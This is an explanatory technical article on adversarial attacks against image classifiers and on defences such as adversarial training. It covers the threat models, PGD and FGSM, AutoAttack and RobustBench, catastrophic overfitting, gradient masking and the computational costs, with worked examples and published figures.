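# Adversarial Training and Fine-Tuning on Perturbed Images: How Well They Work as Defences

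## What are adversarial attacks and image corruptions, and how is resistance to them measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. They do very well on pictures like those in their training set but much worse on two kinds of altered picture. The first kind has been changed slightly and deliberately to make the classifier get it wrong. The second has been degraded by noise, blur, fog or file compression, without any intent to fool the classifier.

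The most direct remedy is to train on altered images, in one of two main ways. Adversarial training means attacking the model throughout training and teaching it the right answer for each attacked image. The trainer recomputes the attacks at every step, because an image that fooled the model earlier may not fool it now. Distortion fine-tuning means taking a model that already works and training it further on images with one chosen degradation, such as blur. Some papers also call this "adversarial", although it involves no attacker.

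### From pixels to a wrong answer

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, which, according to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and divided into ten classes such as airplane, bird and ship. Each image is 32 pixels square and has a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. ImageNet is far larger and its images are more detailed. The commonly used version comes from a recognition contest and has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018).

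The network turns its list of numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe this standard arrangement in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Each slope gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number increased slightly. Ordinary training computes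 the slopes for the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

An attacker runs the same calculation the other way round. The weights stay fixed, the attacker works out the slopes for the pixels, and then moves the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

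x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the list of slopes of the loss, one for each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value goes up or down by exactly ε. On handwritten digits, one type of network misread about 1% of ordinary test images but 89.4% of the attacked ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. The test used a large ε, a quarter of the range from black to white, though a person can still read such digits easily.

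Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why small changes do so much damage needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, weights averaging 0.01 in size, and an ε of about 0.03, the sum moves by almost 1 even though no pixel changes visibly. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, since about half the changes push the sum up and half push it down. Because the damage depends on the direction of each change, a model can tolerate a good deal of random speckle and still fail against an alteration nobody can see.

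Projected gradient descent (PGD) refines the crude single-step attack by taking many smaller steps. It recomputes the slopes after each step and, if the picture has changed more than permitted, brings it back within the limit.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. Testing a model against such examples requires a threat model, which specifies what counts as "slightly" and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

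An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer.

Attackers differ mainly in whether they have white-box access, meaning the complete model including its weights, or only black-box access, meaning anything less. Some black-box attackers can send the model a limited number of queries and see its probabilities, while others see only the winning class. Most evaluations of defences assume white-box access, for two good reasons. Security engineers have long held that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, and a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, though the reverse does not hold. Secrecy is also weaker protection than it seems because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker with only query access can train a substitute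 model, attack that, and use the resulting images against the real target.

Capability comes down, in most of this research, to a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A norm is a way of boiling a whole list of changes down to one size. The general formula, for a list of changes v, is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

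With p = 1 this is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it is the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit the largest change swamps all the others, and the result, the l-infinity norm, is simply that largest change. Three grey pixels are enough to show how differently the norms behave:

| Change to the three pixels | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
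| +0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| +0.03, +0.03, −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.052 | 0.03 |
| 0, +0.09, 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

For the first row, l1 is 0.03 + 0.04, l2 is the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², and l-infinity is the larger of 0.03 and 0.04. An l1 budget of 0.08 permits only the first row, and an l2 budget of 0.06 permits the first and second. An l-infinity budget of 0.035 permits only the second, in which the attacker changes every pixel slightly.

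The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight steps. On ImageNet the convention is 4/255, but an undefended network can fail under much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner made one misclassify ImageNet pictures by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel. The usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is on a different scale from the l-infinity budget. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, it allows a change of only about 2.3 steps in each.

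These budgets are a convenience. They assume that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows, and they leave out rotation, stickers, odd lighting and other changes a real attacker might try. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. A bad score under a norm budget is therefore strong evidence of weakness, but a good score is evidence only of resistance to changes within that budget.

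### Corruptions without an attacker

A common corruption is a degradation not aimed at any model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the test sets that most later work uses. They took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 corruptions by algorithm, in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
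- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption is applied at five severities, from barely noticeable to severe, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. Together these form ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed both to test how well a model handles corruptions it hasn't seen before. They asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions and to say so clearly if they did, and they supplied four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for tuning. Distortion fine-tuning can easily break that rule, for example by training a model on Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15.

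Their summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a fixed yardstick. For a corruption c,

CE(c) = [E₁(c) + E₂(c) + … + E₅(c)] for the model ÷ [E₁(c) + E₂(c) + … + E₅(c)] for AlexNet

where E₁ to E₅ are the error rates at the five severities. The mCE is the average of the 15 values of CE, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

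Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averaged over the five severities is 88.6%, and that of ResNet-50, a widely used later network, is about 70.9%. ResNet-50's CE for Gaussian noise is therefore 70.9 ÷ 88.6, or 80%. (Averages give the same ratio as sums because both sums are divided by five.) Under changed brightness, the average errors are 56.5% for AlexNet and about 32.2% for ResNet-50, which gives a CE of 57%. If these were the only two corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE would be 68.5%. Over all 15, it is 76.7%.

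ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures because it makes fewer mistakes in general. Its error on clean pictures is 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version of the score, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's figure. For Gaussian noise, error rises by 47.0 points for ResNet-50 and 45.1 points for AlexNet, a ratio of 104%. ResNet-50's relative score averaged over all the corruptions is 105%, so corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's.

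### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Corruption accuracy is the same share on corrupted images, averaged over a set of corruptions and severities, without dividing by AlexNet's error rate. It can be much lower than clean accuracy. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with standard training and measured 95.1% clean accuracy and 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, report that accuracy often drops by as much as 30–40% on degraded images.

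*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the permitted perturbations, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Computing the exact figure is intractable in general, so researchers report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

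Robust accuracy measures a model's worst case, while corruption accuracy measures its average case. A tester can estimate the average by counting errors on a few thousand corrupted images, but finding the worst case takes a search, because random trials hardly ever hit a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A model can therefore do well on average and still do very badly in the worst case. Good worst-case performance doesn't guarantee a good average either, because it covers only changes inside the budget, and fog or heavy blur alters pixels by far more than 8/255.

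### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weak attack overstates a model's robust accuracy. For years, most researchers tested their own defences with PGD, using settings they chose themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two problems with this. The fixed step size may be wrong for the model, and the cross-entropy loss can become flat. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves every answer unchanged, but the top probability becomes so close to 1 that the computed gradients round to zero and give the attack no direction in which to change the image. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from an attack and so makes the model look robust when it is not.

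Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks one after another, each only on the images that have survived so far:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
2. the same method with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot flatten
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradients, so masking them does not stop it

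AutoAttack has no settings for the tester to tune, so a poor choice of settings can't weaken the test. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported for nearly all of them. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and an attacker who studies one particular defence may still do better.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to test models on the same terms. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves, with white-box access and fixed budgets. For each model they record clean accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture, publication venue and any use of extra training data. If another attack has reduced the robust accuracy further, they list that figure too. They exclude models that have zero gradients by design, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because standard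 attacks tend to fail on these whether or not they are robust. A separate ranking covers common corruptions.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard: 98 for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity at 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 under l2 at 0.5, 38 for CIFAR-100 under l-infinity at 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet under l-infinity at 4/255. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 l-infinity models has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Out of 10,000 test images, it misclassifies about 640 without an attack and roughly another 1,830 under AutoAttack. It classifies the remaining 7,528 correctly, though a stronger attack could lower that number.

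## How does adversarial training work?

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low average loss after an attacker has done the worst permitted damage to each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this goal into the formula that most later work uses:

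min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for all the weights of the network.
- x, y and L are the image, its correct label and the loss, as in the FGSM formula.
- E is the average over all pairs of image and label, in practice over the training set.
- δ is the attacker's change, with one number for each colour value in the image.
- S is the set of permitted changes. Under an l-infinity budget every entry of δ lies between −ε and +ε, and x + δ must also remain a valid image.

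In the inner part of the formula, the weights are fixed, and the attacker picks the permitted change to each image that increases the network's loss most. In the outer part, the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these worst cases. If the trainer could bring the whole expression close to zero, hardly any image would have a permitted change that fools the network.

The inner maximum is NP-hard to compute, as *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out, so no known method finds it quickly for large networks. Trainers therefore use an attack that approximates it. The accuracy of the approximation matters a great deal, because a network can learn to resist a poor attack without becoming robust.

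Random noise is a very poor attack, and training on it does little to protect a model from stronger ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images in which every pixel was randomly pushed up or down by ε. It still misread 86.2% of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), almost as many as with no defence. Training on FGSM images instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

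### One training step

Mądry and colleagues' inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For each small batch of training images, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and +ε.
2. Run the network on x + δ, compute the slope of the loss for each colour value, and move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y)).
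3. Clip any entry of δ that has left the range from −ε to +ε, and any colour value that has left the valid range. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Compute the slopes for the weights on the final attacked images and update the weights in the usual way: θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y), where η is the learning rate.

Although the attack is named for gradient descent, it increases the loss by descending on the loss's negative. After updating the model's weights, the trainer discards the attacked images and uses the new weights to compute the attack on the next batch.

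For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 and a budget that let each colour value change by at most 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. For example, the random start might move a colour value from 100 to 103. If the loss rises with this value, the next three steps raise it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings 109 back to 108. If the slope then changes sign because the other pixels have also changed, the next step lowers the value to 106. The attack takes several steps so that it can respond to such reversals, which can't be detected from the slope at the original image.

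Step 5 treats δ as a constant, although the attack would have chosen a different δ for different weights. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation by which the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the ordinary loss at the exact worst-case image. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment, and found that the loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily during training.

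They also checked whether PGD gets near the maximum loss. For several test images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget. The runs on each image ended at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. The experiment can't rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

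The network also needs enough capacity to learn the harder task. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, even though the same networks learned to classify well when trained on clean images.

Many versions differ in the loss they use to update the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean and attacked images, while Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images only. TRADES, a popular variant, uses the loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image.

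### An example with an exact answer

PGD is unnecessary for a linear classifier, because the inner maximum has a formula. For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no bias term receives three inputs, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), with the correct label y = +1. It computes the weighted sum w·x and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the answer is right. Here it is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), or about 0.313 in this example.

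Moving one input by δᵢ shifts the margin by y·wᵢ·δᵢ. The attacker does most damage by moving each input the full ε against the sign of y·wᵢ, which costs ε·|wᵢ| of margin. Over all the inputs the loss of margin is ε times the l1 norm of w, and the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁))

The l1 norm of w is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, which gives:

| ε | Worst-case input | Margin | Logistic loss |
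|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.420 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.05 | 0.718 |

The answer flips once ε exceeds 1/3.5, or about 0.286. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 updates the weights on the attacked input (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are about (2.14, −0.90, 0.60). A new worst-case attack of size 0.1 then leaves a margin of 0.77 instead of 0.65, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.420 to 0.382.

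Goodfellow and colleagues derived this closed form and compared it with l1 regularisation, an older technique that adds the l1 norm of the weights to the training loss to keep them small. In adversarial training the norm sits inside the loss, next to the margin, so the loss penalises the weights less once the classifier is confidently right. They also found that an undefended linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong under adversarial perturbations with ε = 0.25.

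### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

In the linear example, FGSM's single step finds the exact worst case because the slopes are the same everywhere within the budget. In a deep network the slopes change from point to point, so a single long step may miss the worst case. But one step takes much less computation than seven short ones, and it is good enough when the budget is small. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10, single-step training matched ten-step PGD training almost exactly up to a budget of 6/255.

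At the usual 8/255, training in their run went well until about epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Then, within a single epoch, accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Their own FGSM-trained network ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. Someone tracking only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, would have thought the training had succeeded.

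Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to the shape of the loss. They compared the direction of the loss's slope at each image with its direction at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. The slope's direction now changed so sharply around each image that the slope at the image itself no longer pointed towards the harmful changes. FGSM then produces harmless images, and training on them teaches the network nothing more about resisting attacks. PGD still finds harmful changes because it measures the slope again after every short step.

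In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) mapped the same distortion by varying the length of the single step. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 resisted steps of 6/255 but failed against smaller steps of 2/255, because it had learned to cope only with changes of roughly one size.

As a remedy, Wong and colleagues proposed starting the single step from a random point within the budget. This raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44%, and to 46% with a step of 10/255, but accuracy collapsed again with a step of 16/255. They thought the random start worked by giving the network more varied examples.

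Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation and rejected it. They forced every PGD training example to the corners of the budget, where each colour value changes by exactly ε, and lost no robustness, so variety can't be the main reason the random start helps. They propose instead that a random start shortens the average change, and the slope is a better guide over short distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 and no randomness supported this, reaching 45.35% against 45.60% with the random start, when they stopped both runs before any collapse. The random start doesn't reliably prevent collapse, though. In their experiments it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy at 10/255 was zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

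Teymourian and colleagues propose a method that adds variety by drawing step sizes at random, up to a limit that depends on how curved the loss is. Their results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the limit. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, accuracy under PGD was 45.6% with the full method, 45.4% without the random draws, and 17.2% without the adaptive limit.

Training doesn't correct the problem by itself because gradient descent follows the training loss, which barely changes as robustness is lost, so almost nothing moves the weights back. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a collapsing network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust during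 the collapse. Along a straight line from that average to the collapsed weights, the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%, but about three quarters of the robustness disappeared. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a different account, in which the network treats the attack's own pattern as a trigger, much as a model with a planted backdoor does.

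Pan's remedy is to restore the averaged weights whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. With this remedy, a single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs did not collapse in any of four runs, but Pan calculates that so few runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Methods that work well on one dataset can also fail on another. Two fast methods, N-FGSM and AAER, score above 47% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in Pan's comparison, but below 2% on PathMNIST in Teymourian and colleagues' tests. It is therefore essential to test any network trained with a single-step attack against a multi-step attack with enough steps. In Pan's collapsed network, robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD climbed to 86%, a clear case of gradient masking.

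### Training, fine-tuning and retraining

People use "adversarial training" loosely for three practices, which differ in where the weights start and in when the trainer computes the attacks:

| Practice | Starting weights | When the trainer computes the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | random | at every step, against the current weights |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | an existing model's | at every step, against the current weights |
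| Adversarial retraining | usually an existing model's | once, against an earlier version of the model |

Mądry and colleagues trained their model from scratch. In *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead started with a model already trained on clean images. They then alternated between equal numbers of clean and freshly attacked images, hoping to keep the model's existing accuracy. Both approaches solve the same min-max problem.

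Adversarial retraining solves a different problem from adversarial training. It fixes the attacked images in advance, so it has no inner maximisation and uses the stored images as extra training data. The literature often blurs this distinction. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022), for example, describes Mądry and colleagues' method as retraining the model on a dataset that includes PGD samples, but omits the recomputation of those samples that makes the method work.

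A stored set becomes less effective during training because each stored change was computed against earlier weights. If training changes the third weight of the linear classifier above from 0.5 to −0.5, the stored attack for ε = 0.1 still lowers the third input by 0.1, but this now helps the classifier. The stored attack reduces the margin by 0.25 in total, while a fresh attack of the same size reduces it by 0.35. A deep network has millions of weights and slopes that vary from point to point, so its stored attacks can lose far more of their effect.

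On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. It scored almost as high, 86.0%, on seven-step PGD images computed against a normally trained copy of the network, but only 50.0% on seven-step PGD images computed against the robust network itself. A model can therefore do very well on a stored set of adversarial images and still fail half the time or more against an attacker with white-box access, who can compute new images against it.

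The early digit experiments gave a different result, but later work on catastrophic overfitting gives good reason to distrust the test behind it. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made against the original model and only 17.9% of those made against itself. The latter came from a single FGSM step, the same kind of attack the network had trained on.

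### What it costs

Each PGD step requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. The weight update requires another pair of passes, so training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, or eight times as much for the usual seven steps.

Researchers have found two main ways to reduce the computation adversarial training needs. "Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass. It trains on each batch several times in a row, updating both the attack and the weights each time, and goes through the dataset proportionally fewer times to keep the total computation about the same. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), training on each batch twice gave about 34% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Training on each batch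 eight times raised this to about 46% in nearly the same training time, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 86.0%. "Fast" adversarial training is Wong and colleagues' FGSM with a random start, which needs two forward-backward passes per update.

Wong and colleagues timed all three methods on one graphics card, training each until the network reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Pairs of passes per weight update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
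|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, 8 showings per batch | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Fast | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

The times per epoch are very nearly in the ratio 1:2:8, as expected from the number of passes. Free training saves no time overall here because it needs so many more epochs.

Wong and colleagues compare their six minutes of training with more than 80 hours for Mądry and colleagues' original code, but the single-step attack accounts for only a small part of that gap. They cut training with seven-step PGD to 17.5 minutes by using a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls during training. Switching from PGD to the single-step attack made training about 2.8 times faster again. Preventing catastrophic overfitting adds back some of that time. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix, penalises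 differences between slopes within the budget and makes training take about three times as long as with plain FGSM. In Pan's more recent comparison, the strongest existing fast methods take 0.7 to 0.8 hours, Pan's own method takes 1.05 hours, and PGD training takes about two hours.

Memory is also a constraint for large pretrained models. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) fine-tuned an 85-million-weight vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest slopes, then froze all but the top 5% of the weights in the main layers, which left 3.6% of the network free to change. Robust accuracy was about the same as with full fine-tuning. Accuracy under PGD was 44.4% with the selected weights, but only 11.9% when they updated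 a random 5% instead. These results are compatible with Hou and colleagues' argument that every layer must adapt for a network to resist attacks, because the selected weights can lie in any layer.

The sparse method cut peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB but barely changed the time per training step, which went from 1.12 to 1.11 seconds, because the computer still has to run every attack step and compute all the gradients. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning large models that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, took 1.63 seconds per step in the same test, slower than full fine-tuning.

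## How much does adversarial training protect against the attack it was trained on?

Adversarial training gives partial protection against the attack used in training, and for several years the published figures overstated how much. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a white-box attacker can reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about zero. The most robust network on record still classifies about three in four attacked images correctly, which is less protection than the first large experiments seemed to show.

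### Single-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet. At every training step, they replaced half of the images in the batch with newly computed attacked versions. They chose the budget for each attacked image at random, up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. Their attack was a variant of the single-step FGSM attack that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

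At a budget of 8/255, this attack cut the accuracy of a standard network from 78.4% to 27.2%. The adversarially trained network scored 74.5% under the same attack and lost less than a percentage point of clean accuracy.

The success did not extend to multi-step attacks. Against a multi-step version of the same attack, the trained network scored 3.0% and the standard network 1.8%. Against another multi-step attack, which raises the loss on the correct class, the trained network scored 23.5% and the standard network 26.4%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but this did not help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

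Some of Kurakin and colleagues' networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones. A network trained and tested with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of attacked images. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the test must have been flawed. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and the change is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It disappears if the attack takes several steps or doesn't use the correct label. With the least-likely-class attack, a comparable network scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier digit classifier also leaked labels, but nobody had noticed because it did so on only 79 of 10,000 test images.

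Kurakin and colleagues still saw reason for optimism about defending against attackers without access to the weights. Such attackers must compute their images on a substitute network, and multi-step attacks transfer poorly between networks. With two copies of Inception v3 trained from different starting weights, 56–58% of the FGSM images that fooled one copy also fooled the other, compared with only 13–15% of images from the multi-step least-likely-class attack. The trained network therefore seemed to resist single-step attacks such as FGSM, which are the ones that transfer best.

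### How the training hid the gradients

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that most of this resistance disappears when the attack makes a small random move before computing the slope. On the same network, with a budget of 16/256, the original single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%. Adding the random move, while keeping the total change within the same budget, raised the error rate to 64.8%. For the undefended network the two figures were 69.6% and 80.0%, so the apparent benefit of the training shrank from 43 points to 15.

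Two steps along the gradient did less damage to the trained network (58.3%) than one random step followed by one gradient step. Close to each image, the network's gradient was a worse guide to harmful changes than a random direction. Adversarial images computed on undefended networks fooled the trained network 35–36% of the time, more often than single-step images computed on the trained network itself, so an attacker could do better without access to its weights.

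This is gradient masking, and it follows from the training goal. The loss on single-step attacks can be low because no harmful change exists within the budget, or because the single step fails to find the harmful changes that do exist. The training loss doesn't distinguish between these cases. Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of the second. Attacks computed on the trained network fooled an undefended Inception v3 36.4% of the time, compared with 42–44% for attacks computed on other undefended networks, so training had weakened the attack even against a network with no defence. The catastrophic overfitting that later researchers saw on CIFAR-10 is a sudden and extreme form of the same failure.

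### Training on fixed attacks

To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the attacks from other networks that were already trained and kept fixed, because a network in training cannot weaken attacks computed on other networks. The worst error rate over 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in the training fell from 40.8% to about 34% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a larger network with a clean error rate of 20.2%. The larger network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences.

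The method achieved little against white-box attackers. Its error rates were similar to those of Kurakin and colleagues' network under multi-step attacks and under the attack with the random first step. An average over attacks can also be misleading. The defence that won the competition's final round scored 95.3% on average but only 11.8% under some attacks.

Adversarial retraining relies even more heavily on fixed attacks. In cascade adversarial training, Na and colleagues (2018) attacked one network with a multi-step method, added the resulting images to the training set, and trained a second network on the enlarged set with single-step attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that the second network was 16% accurate under a strong white-box attack with a budget of 0.015, just under 4/255. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training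 keeps accuracy above 70% at that budget. The second network also trained on single-step attacks, which is itself a weakness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing the attacks.

Some later studies of stored attacks report better results, but their tests were much easier. Durán et al. (2023), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, retrained small networks on five datasets. They divided a portion of the training images among three attacks, including FGSM, and stored the attacked images. For CIFAR-10, this gave 6,000 attacked images in an enlarged training set of 47,999. They compared training a new network on the enlarged set, continuing to train the existing network on that set, and continuing to train the existing network on the attacked images alone.

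| Dataset | Before retraining | Best result after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 66.9% |
| Intel (natural scenes) | 68.7% | 75.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 84.8% | 97.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.4% | 90.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.7% | 99.2% |

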